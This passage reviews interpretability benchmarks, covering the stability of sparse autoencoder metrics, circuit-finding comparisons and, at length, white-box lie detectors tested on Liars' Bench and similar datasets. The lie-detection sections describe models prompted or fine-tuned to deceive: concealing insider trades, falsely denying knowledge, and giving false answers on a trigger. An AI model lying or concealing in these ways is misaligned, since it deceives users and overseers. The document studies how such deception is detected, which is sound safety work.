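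A comparison on held-out concepts is still unfair if one method was tuned far more than another. The more heavily tuned method may perform better on new concepts, but its rank would partly reflect the extra tuning. Each method should therefore have the same tuning budget, which could be measured in settings tried, compute or labelled examples. The choice of measure can favour different methods. Difference in means, for example, has little to tune besides its steering strength but needs labelled examples for every concept, while an SAE has many possible features and can work without labels. A sensible report would give scores at several budgets to show whether the order changes.

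When Bauer and colleagues compared training recipes for oracles, they used 50 million tokens and the same learning rate for every run, and tested each of the main changes with three runs. Their new recipe raised the average AObench score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single step, to 0.310, came from a new set of training questions. A language model wrote these by splitting a chain of thought in two and asking about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first.

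Some of that gain may be specific to AObench. Bauer and colleagues used it to compare layers and injection strengths, and they wrote the new questions to reduce the vagueness and fabrication it measures. However, scores rose on most of the eleven evaluations, and no single one accounted for the gain. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains as marginal in capability and substantial in ease of use.

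Testing on a second benchmark, built by someone else, is the strictest of these checks. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on the chain-of-thought tasks from Ivanova and colleagues and found that the oracles could match simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. CHIVE would be a harder test for the new recipe, because an activation oracle tested there gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

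## Are sparse autoencoder scores stable enough to rank?

A second benchmark is a useful check only if its own scores are stable. Researchers ran into this problem earlier with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) examined metrics all meant to measure how faithfully a map reflects the classifier, and found that they ranked saliency methods inconsistently.

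For language models, the most direct measurements of agreement between metrics come from studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These studies mostly rank SAE designs, not different kinds of tool, so they help answer whether a new version of a tool really improves on the old one, which the experiments on training recipes left open.

### What SAEBench measures

Nobody knows which features a language model really uses, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, instead scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight indirect metrics. Six of these matter most here:

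- Reconstruction measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's approximation replaces its activations.
- For automated interpretability, a language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.
- Sparse probing picks the few features that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it, often just one feature, and trains a classifier on them.
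- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which profession and gender always go together. It switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy on balanced data comes back.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier per profession. It switches off the features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.
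- RAVEL tests whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second.

The designs ranked differently on different metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested sets of features, each able to reconstruct the activations by itself, did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. But they were worse at reconstruction than some simpler designs. The order of two other designs, p-annealing and gated SAEs, also reversed between reconstruction and a test for features with unexpected gaps.

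The ranking also depended on the language model. Matryoshka autoencoders had an advantage on SCR in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Pythia represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. They also advise against combining the metrics into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

Some of these disagreements could be real, since a design can be good at one thing and bad at another, but others could be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), an audit by one of the people who built SAEBench, helps to separate the two. It covers five of the metrics above (all except reconstruction) and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

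### Running the same test again

Chanin first ran each metric five times on one published SAE, changing only the random seed. Because the SAE stayed the same, all the variation in its scores came from the metric. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
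| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features switched off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The minimum reliable difference is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each tested once, that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With plenty of data the threshold would be 1.96 times that. But s is itself an estimate from only five runs, so Chanin uses the larger multiplier from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

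minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

If two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.75 on the older version of sparse probing, the gap of 0.03 could easily be noise because it is below the threshold of 0.035. Testing each SAE three times and averaging the scores lowers the threshold to 2.78 × √(2/3) × s, or about 0.020, which makes the same gap reliable. (Chanin gives a multiplier of 1.6 for three runs, but the formula gives 2.3.) On the version with 113 datasets, a gap of 0.03 would be reliable after one run of each SAE.

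The percentages are a poor guide to which metrics can rank SAEs, because a ranking depends on how large the noise is compared with the gaps between the SAEs' scores. TPP with 50 features and SCR with 500 have almost the same minimum reliable difference, but their percentages are 23% and 6.2%. TPP's percentage is higher mostly because its average score is close to zero.

These thresholds also leave out variation between training runs, which matters when comparing designs. Training the same design again produces a different SAE, which may score differently even if the metric itself has no noise.

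### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of text and ran the metrics at intervals during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, a common design that keeps only the strongest features in each batch. Most scores rose over time, but SCR and TPP with 500 features fell for all four SAEs.

SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at the setting Chanin treats as standard, which switches off 10 features. It fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin calculated these rates over 1.4 billion tokens, so the drops come to about 0.09 and 0.05, both larger than the minimum reliable difference of 0.031.

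Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad metric, which assumes that training improves an SAE in every respect. That assumption may be wrong. In *SAEBench*, SCR scores also got worse for most designs as the SAEs got larger, and Karvonen and colleagues suggested that larger SAEs split a concept among several narrower features. If longer training does the same, switching off a fixed number of features would remove less of the concept, and the lower score would be accurate.

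That explanation doesn't fit TPP well. Splitting should do the most harm when only a few features are switched off, but TPP scores rose with 10 features or fewer and fell with 50 or more. Still, it is hard to determine how scores on a real model should change without knowing the right answer.

### Synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data supplies the right answer. In their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, invent 16,384 features and give each one a direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions. A program decides which features are active in each sample and adds up their directions:

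a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here a is the artificial activation, cᵢ is the strength of feature i (zero if it is inactive) and b is a constant. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAE receives only a as input, and after training, researchers can compare the features it learned with the true ones.

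They pair SAE features with true features and measure how closely their directions match. They also measure whether each SAE feature is active at the right times.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, five designs at seven sparsity levels each, and built artificial versions of three metrics. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the match in direction. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 features, while TPP and SCR switched off 10, 100 or 500 features.

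| Metric | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single true features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores agree reasonably well with the ground truth at every setting. But they poorly distinguish good SAEs from one another, because with 16 features nearly all of these SAEs classified single true features with more than 99% accuracy. Their match in direction still varied widely, from 0.56 to 0.79.

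SCR with 500 features gives better SAEs lower scores. Even with 10 features, it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE built from the true features. This is a fault in the metric, since no trained SAE can be better than a perfect one.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case against SCR is strong when it switches off 50 or more features but weaker at 10, where SCR ordered the trained SAEs about as well as sparse probing with one feature did. Chanin also found that the correlation for SCR at 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data. However, each variant had only five trained SAEs, and correlations across so few vary widely by chance.

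TPP scores with 500 features fell during training on a real model, but on synthetic data they correlated with the truth at 0.60. A control experiment suggests that this correlation is misleading. The SAEs had room for only 4,096 features, which Chanin assumed would be roughly the 4,096 most common ones. When the test used rarer features, which the SAEs should not have learned, the correlation was even higher, at 0.71.

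If researchers drop SCR and TPP, the case for Matryoshka SAEs gets weaker, because they led on only five metrics, including these two. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide some independent support for Matryoshka SAEs, which matched the true features best on their synthetic data despite poor reconstruction. Another design, matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly.

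But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used the same synthetic data and found the opposite for Matryoshka SAEs, which came last of the four designs compared. With 100 active features, Matryoshka's match to the true features was 0.375, compared with 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.825 for TopK, a related design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test. With 20 active features, Matryoshka was still last, but almost level with BatchTopK.

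Several differences could explain this. Korznikov and colleagues compared each true feature with the closest SAE feature, so several true features could match the same SAE feature, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso required one-to-one matches. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed how they trained their Matryoshka SAEs to keep more features in use, which improved the results. So the ranking of SAE designs can depend on the training details and the definition of a match, even when the true features are known.

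### Do the metrics agree with one another?

Chanin then tested whether different metrics rank the same SAEs in the same order, using two groups of SAEs. The first group was the four SAEs from the training test, which differ a lot. The second was four Matryoshka SAEs that differ only in how many nested sets each training step used. Chanin ranked the SAEs in each group by every metric that could distinguish them at all, then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of metrics.

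The mean correlation was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Even within the older version of sparse probing, the rankings of the similar SAEs from one feature and from ten had a correlation of −0.4.

Each of these correlations is based on only four SAEs, and with so few, even perfect agreement could be chance. The averages cover hundreds of metric pairs in the first group and more than a hundred in the second, but every pair in a group uses the same four SAEs, and many of the metrics are the same test at different settings. The two averages therefore describe only eight SAEs, and another eight might give quite different numbers.

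Low agreement could mean that the metrics measure different things, but noise alone can also lower a correlation. Suppose each of two metrics' scores equals an SAE's true quality plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.89 across the SAEs, its variance is 0.79 and the expected correlation is 0.79/1.79, or 0.44. If the SAEs are more alike and the standard deviation is only 0.30, the variance is 0.09 and the expected correlation is 0.09/1.09, or 0.08. The noise is the same in both cases, so reducing the spread of quality to about a third is enough to produce the whole drop that Chanin observed.

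There is good evidence that noise contributed. Chanin trained each of the four similar variants three times, which shows how consistently a metric ranks them across training runs. A metric with inconsistent rankings is unlikely to agree with other metrics. The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets and one feature was fairly consistent, with a mean correlation of 0.67 between the rankings from different runs. The mean correlation was −0.33 for the older version of sparse probing and −0.20 for SCR with 10 features. Averaging Chanin's figures for all 28 metrics outside the basic reconstruction group gives about 0.09.

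Most metrics were also unreliable for picking the best variant. For nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored highest in each of the three training runs. If the top variant were random, this would happen 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 metrics, so the metrics did only somewhat better than chance.

The variant with two nested sets scored best on the version of sparse probing with five features and 113 datasets in all three training runs, while the variant with one nested set had the best reconstruction error. This disagreement is repeatable, so noise is probably not the full explanation, and the two metrics seem to measure different things.

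The SCR results support the same conclusion. With 20 features, 68% of the variance in SCR scores came from differences between training runs of the same variant, and only 17% from changes between checkpoints within a run. SCR therefore consistently scored some trained SAEs higher than others. If those SAEs were better, other metrics should have scored them higher too, because Chanin compared the metrics on the same trained SAEs. In the earlier score model, this disagreement looks like interaction between the SAE and the metric. Estimating how much of it is interaction and how much is noise would take many more than four SAEs, each trained several times.

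For now, SAEBench works best for comparing SAEs that differ a lot. This is a serious limitation because most work on SAE design involves small changes, and a developer who tests each version once may be choosing among them almost at random.

### Trained SAEs against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler check of whether the metrics distinguish a properly trained SAE from a partly random one. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In two baselines, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest as usual. In a third, they let training move each decoder direction only a limited distance from its random starting point.

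These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is too strong. They use the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline in this table matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across all the models and layers they tested, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, even with only three runs each.

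The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. It can still reach a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with a feature orthogonal to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

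Even so, the results weaken the case for ranking SAEs by score. Freezing the decoder at random directions lowered the sparse probing score by only 0.03, so good designs are hard to tell apart on this metric. The fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, two leading designs, differed by only 0.017.

RAVEL has a similar problem on the other two layers tested, where every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fully preserve the second fact but fail to change the first. RAVEL can hardly rank SAEs on layers where none of them makes the edit work.

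Some metrics can also miss severe damage. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a published SAE so that each feature was paired with the wrong direction. The scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability did not change beyond noise, because both depend only on when features are active. The RAVEL score, however, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

### Do the scores predict usefulness?

Steering uses the decoder's directions, so an SAE with a shuffled decoder would keep its automated interpretability score but steer the model towards the wrong concepts. The score therefore can't fully predict how well an SAE steers, though the two might still be correlated in ordinary SAEs.

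*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them by interpretability and by steering. The interpretability scores came from SAEBench's method and the steering scores from *AxBench*'s. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

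The correlation was positive in all three language models but varied with sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 among those with about 520 active features per token. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, so the exact values are uncertain. Noise in either score would lower tau, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.298.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that seemed best for steering, judged by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering improved, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They take this as further evidence that interpretability and usefulness diverge. The drop in correlation could also be another effect of a narrow range, if choosing good features from every SAE made their steering performance more similar.

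Tests on practical tasks have been less favourable to SAEs in general. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, in a test that included prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for several uses, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction quality may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

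These studies compare SAEs with other tools, so they do not show that SAEBench ranks SAEs incorrectly, but they do limit what a high rank means. The most reliable metric in Chanin's audit, sparse probing on 113 datasets, is based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on SAE features did not consistently beat ordinary ones in difficult conditions. A new SAE could therefore make a repeatable gain on that metric and still be no better than a linear probe at the same task.

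Benchmark developers sometimes use agreement with SAEBench as evidence that a new metric works. One example comes from Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, who wanted a measure of interpretability that did not need a language model as a judge. They wrote pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject and measured how differently an SAE's features responded. Their score is

C + I − αS

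where C is the largest difference between the two stories, I is the largest departure from the average response across all subjects, and S is a penalty that depends on how sparse the SAE is.

Across 48 SAEs, the rank correlation with SAEBench's interpretability scores was 0.55 without the penalty, 0.68 with α = 1 and 0.71 with α = 0.25. Gulko and colleagues chose α = 0.25 because it gave the best agreement, and they report the 0.71 on the same 48 SAEs they used to choose it. They could not check the result on their other 45 SAEs, which had no public SAEBench scores.

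Tuning α probably inflated the figure only a little, since α is a single number and most of the gain came from adding the penalty at all. The penalty is the bigger problem because an SAE's sparsity can be measured without the stories, and Gulko and colleagues do not report how well sparsity alone would have predicted the SAEBench scores. The agreement is also with just one SAEBench metric, automated interpretability, which did not detect the shuffled decoder.

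## Do lie detectors and circuit-finding methods keep their order across datasets?

The order of lie detectors, which try to tell when a model says something it believes is false, changes almost completely from one dataset to another. Circuit-finding methods, which find the parts of a network behind a behaviour, mostly keep their order, except at the top. Whether a ranking carries over is easiest to check when researchers have run the same methods on many datasets and published all the scores, as they have for both of these groups.

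### How a probe learns to detect lies

The usual white-box lie detector is a linear probe, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, gave a model the same unfinished fact, such as "The blue whale is the", after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut off the end of each fact so that the probe could not learn whether it came out true. Logistic regression then fits weights w and a constant b to the activations h, so that

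p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. To score a new response, researchers average over its tokens. The hope is that w captures an intention to deceive that all lies have in common.

### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on many kinds of lie. It has 72,863 lies and honest answers, written by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. The seven datasets differ in why the model lies and what it lies about:

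- In instructed deception, the prompt encourages the model to give false facts.
- In the convincing game, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In insider trading, it conceals that it traded on inside information.
- In harm-pressure choice, it picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question because the context is harmful.
- In the harm-pressure knowledge report, it denies knowing the answer to such a question.
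- The last two use fine-tuned models, which deny knowing the user's gender or answer falsely when a trigger appears.

The knowledge report is the hardest lie to detect, because a model that did not know the answer would be honest in giving the same denial. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model judging the transcripts was the best of the original detectors overall but could not detect these lies. Two white-box probes did worse than chance on Llama 3.3 70B. The Mean Probe, trained on instruction pairs, had an AUROC of 0.12, and a probe that reads the model's "No" to the question of whether it had just been deceptive had 0.14. Only a probe trained on examples from the benchmark itself succeeded, with 0.97, which shows that the information was in the activations but the other probes had not learned to use it.

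Al Zami and colleagues then compared the Mean Probe with four detectors that read the middle layer. One is a probe trained in the same way. The role-play detector uses the difference between activations when the model plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The knowledge detector uses the difference between activations when the same denial follows a question the model can answer and when it follows one that nobody can. The fifth detector adds the role-play and knowledge scores together. These are their AUROCs on Llama:

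| Dataset | Mean Probe | Middle-layer probe | Role-play | Knowledge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.972 | 0.912 | 0.641 | 0.865 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.41 | 0.675 | 0.712 | 0.830 | 0.820 |
| Knowledge report | 0.12 | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.909 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.338 | 0.980 | 0.881 | 0.975 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.906 | 0.962 |

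With five detectors, Spearman's rho is 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a detector's ranks on two datasets. Between the convincing game and harm-pressure choice, the ranks differ by 4, 2, 0, 4 and 2. The squares add up to 40, so rho is −1, a complete reversal. The ten pairs of datasets give −1.0, −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, with an average of 0.01. These results show no sign of a common order, though five detectors are very few and one of them is the sum of two others.

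The top detector also changes across datasets, with four of the five coming first on at least one. The combined detector never comes first, but it has the highest average, at 0.906 against 0.899 for the role-play detector (a difference small enough to be chance). It would be a sensible choice for someone who does not know what kind of lie to expect, but a poor one otherwise.

The ranking by average score did not carry over either. Al Zami and colleagues included three of these detectors, rebuilt for other models, in a comparison on eight datasets from a public lie-detection competition, and their order reversed. On Liars' Bench, the combined detector averaged 0.906, role-play 0.899 and the middle-layer probe 0.778. On the competition's datasets, the probe averaged 0.784, role-play 0.705 and the combined detector 0.657.

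Even within the knowledge report, the ranking depends on which answers are included. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial would catch 90% of lies and flag 7% of honest answers, for an AUROC of 0.916, without using the model's internal activity. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only denials with denials, the order of the four middle-layer detectors reversed. The probe fell from first to last, with an AUROC of 0.593, and the knowledge detector rose from last to first, with 0.728. They had designed the knowledge detector for this problem, so its rise is not surprising, but the probe's fall suggests that much of its high score came from recognising the wording of a denial.

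### Ranking detectors that do not work

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, July 2026) extended the benchmark with more probe designs and new training data, including fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Six of its detectors have scores on four of the datasets, at two depths in Mistral Small 24B. A seventh learned from the test datasets themselves, so it serves as a ceiling and is not ranked with the others. The average rank correlation between datasets is −0.28 at the earlier layer and −0.10 at the deeper one.

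Comparing the two depths on the same dataset helps to explain these low correlations:

| Dataset | AUROCs, earlier layer | AUROCs, deeper layer | Rank correlation between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.54–0.76 | 0.44–0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gender secret | 0.40–0.47 | 0.29–0.61 | −0.72 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.47–0.64 | 0.31–0.44 | −0.74 |
| Knowledge report | 0.12–0.19 at the deeper layer, 0.14–0.42 at the earlier | see left | −0.84 |

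The convincing game is the only dataset on which several detectors clearly work, and the order there is almost the same at both depths. Only two adjacent detectors swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. On the other three datasets, most scores are near or below chance, and the order roughly reverses. On the knowledge report at the earlier layer, the top-ranked detector has an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. A detector with 0.14 ranks below it, although reversing its answers would give 0.86. Rankings on these three datasets are therefore weak evidence of which detector is better.

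Changing the representation mattered less than changing the layer. On Gemma 2 27B, Moustafa and colleagues trained the same detectors on raw activations and on SAE features from the same layer. SAE features did not consistently improve the detectors, and the detectors' order stayed mostly the same, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.93 on the four datasets.

### Organisms that believe the opposite of what they say

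Some detectors may fail because the test model is not lying. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender may have learned to repeat the denial without holding any belief that contradicts it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of open model organisms, including *AuditBench*, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied.

They therefore trained 13 organisms on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. One organism reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then does so in its answer. The team kept only responses whose reasoning showed the belief. Since the organisms had been trained on such reasoning, the team also checked whether the belief affected new tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's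 gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of such cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. A judge reads the model's reasoning and answer. The Apollo probe learns from instruction pairs, as described above. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?", and the unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 irrelevant questions. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared:

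| Detector | Prompted lies, reported median | Prompted lies, mean of the two Qwen models | Verified organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | not stated | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The three detectors that do not read the reasoning all did much worse on the organisms than on models prompted to lie. It is less clear whether their order changed. By the reported medians, the Did-You-Lie probe rose from last of the three to first. Those medians are supposed to describe the same base models, but the second column, which comes from the individual scores for the two Qwen models, ranks all four detectors in the same order as on the organisms. The judge leads partly because the team selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

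A further test shows that the detectors failed for different reasons. When the team prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, while the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier stayed near 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened the Did-You-Lie probe, whereas the other two failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

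Model scale changed the detectors' order less than one might expect. Cooney and colleagues list prompted-lying scores for 32 models, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable ones. The judge came first or tied for first on 28 models and last on the other four, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. Those four do not write out their reasoning before answering. Two small Qwen models of similar general ability do, and the judge scored 0.85 and 0.87 on them, so access to reasoning probably affects the judge's performance more than scale does. The Apollo probe beat the Did-You-Lie probe on 22 models, lost on eight and tied on two.

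Errors in the labels can also change a ranking. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the harm-pressure choice dataset, and it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies. If all of those responses were honest, a perfect detector would score only about 0.83 (0.66 + 0.34/2), which is about the best score any detector reached on this dataset in the Llama comparison.

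### Are different lies different targets?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no overall ranking should be expected, because hiding a fact, bluffing and lying under pressure are different things to detect. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using instructions for 16 types of deception, along with other wordings, and tested them on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721, and choosing the best deception-type probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

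The best single probe therefore falls 0.076 short of the best probe for each dataset. Some of that gap is luck, because the team picked each dataset's winner using the same data that gave its score. But the probe that won on one half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.69. This is far above the correlations between datasets in the two Liars' Bench comparisons, which suggests that noise doesn't fully explain why those are lower, although the detectors differ.

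Predicting the best probe from the type of lie is a stricter test. Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 types, and the probe matching the type ranked in the top three on eight of the 16 datasets, compared with about three expected by chance. The type of lie clearly matters, but an auditor who chose a probe by type would often miss the best one.

Their analysis also appears to conflict with the large effect of depth in the other studies. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer explained only 2.7%, but they measured this on samples from three datasets, none of which involved harm pressure. On the knowledge report, Al Zami and colleagues found that moving a probe from layer 20 to layer 40 raised its AUROC from 0.109 to 0.936. The type of lie stayed the same, so different targets cannot explain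 the increase.

There is also some evidence that one detector can detect many kinds of lie if its training data are varied enough. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset averaged 0.73 on the others, while one trained on all the other datasets together averaged 0.85. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They report that these probes work very well in the setting Cooney and colleagues used, where earlier probes had done badly. When two organisms denied having the same hidden goal and only one was lying, a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

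The reply is therefore partly right. Benchmarks should report scores for each type of lie, and a low correlation between two types is not a fault in either dataset. But an auditor often does not know what a model might be lying about, and so needs a detector that performs well across many types.

### Finding circuits

A circuit is the set of components and connections that a network uses for a particular task. For example, a circuit might pick out Mary's name when the model completes a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. In activation patching, researchers run the model on an altered sentence, copy one component's activation into the original run and measure how much the answer changes. Testing every connection this way is slow, so attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A version with integrated gradients takes several steps to improve the estimate.

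Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared such methods on four tasks and four models. To score a circuit C, they replace activations outside it with activations from an altered input. Let m be how strongly the model favours the original answer over the answer to the altered input. The circuit's faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. One of their two main scores is the average distance of f from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is perfect. Random circuits score about 0.7.

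Seven methods have scores for all 11 combinations of task and model. Here are three of the combinations:

| Method | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Gemma 2 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, integrated gradients on activations | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Connections, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Connections, plain gradients | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
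| Connections, plain gradients with average activations | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Components, integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Components, plain gradients | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes (no patching) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

In the first column, the methods rank 1 to 7 from top to bottom. In the last column, they rank 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The squared differences add up to 18, so rho is 1 − 108/336, or 0.68. Across all 55 pairs of combinations, the average rho is 0.86 and the lowest is 0.56.

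This high average mostly reflects large gaps between good and bad methods. The first three methods in the table take the top three places in nine of the 11 combinations, but their order varies. Each ranks first or ties for first among the seven methods in six or seven combinations. The gaps between them are mostly tiny, but on Llama's science questions the first method does much worse than the other two. A developer could safely use this benchmark to rule out the component-level methods, but not to choose among the top three.

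Agreement between tasks does not guarantee that a method finds the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a circuit they had specified, and measured how well each method identified its connections. The ranking on this test correlates at 0.60 on average with the other 11 rankings. Integrated gradients on inputs, which they judged the best method overall, tied for fourth of the seven methods. Exact activation patching, which was too slow to run in every case, did best on the name task in GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples may have lowered its score.

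The benchmark's other track tests how well methods find the features of an activation that hold a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from labelled interventions, has the best average across layers in 19 of 20 comparisons. SAE features do worse than the activation's ordinary dimensions in all 16 comparisons that include both.

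But the leading method depends on how the scores are summarised. For the answer itself on Gemma's easier science questions, swapping the whole activation ranks last when scores are averaged across layers (63%) but first when each method is scored at its best layer (100%). These methods were also only baselines, and according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), later entries improved substantially on this track by using non-linear methods. For finding circuits, combining methods and filtering out unstable components worked well.

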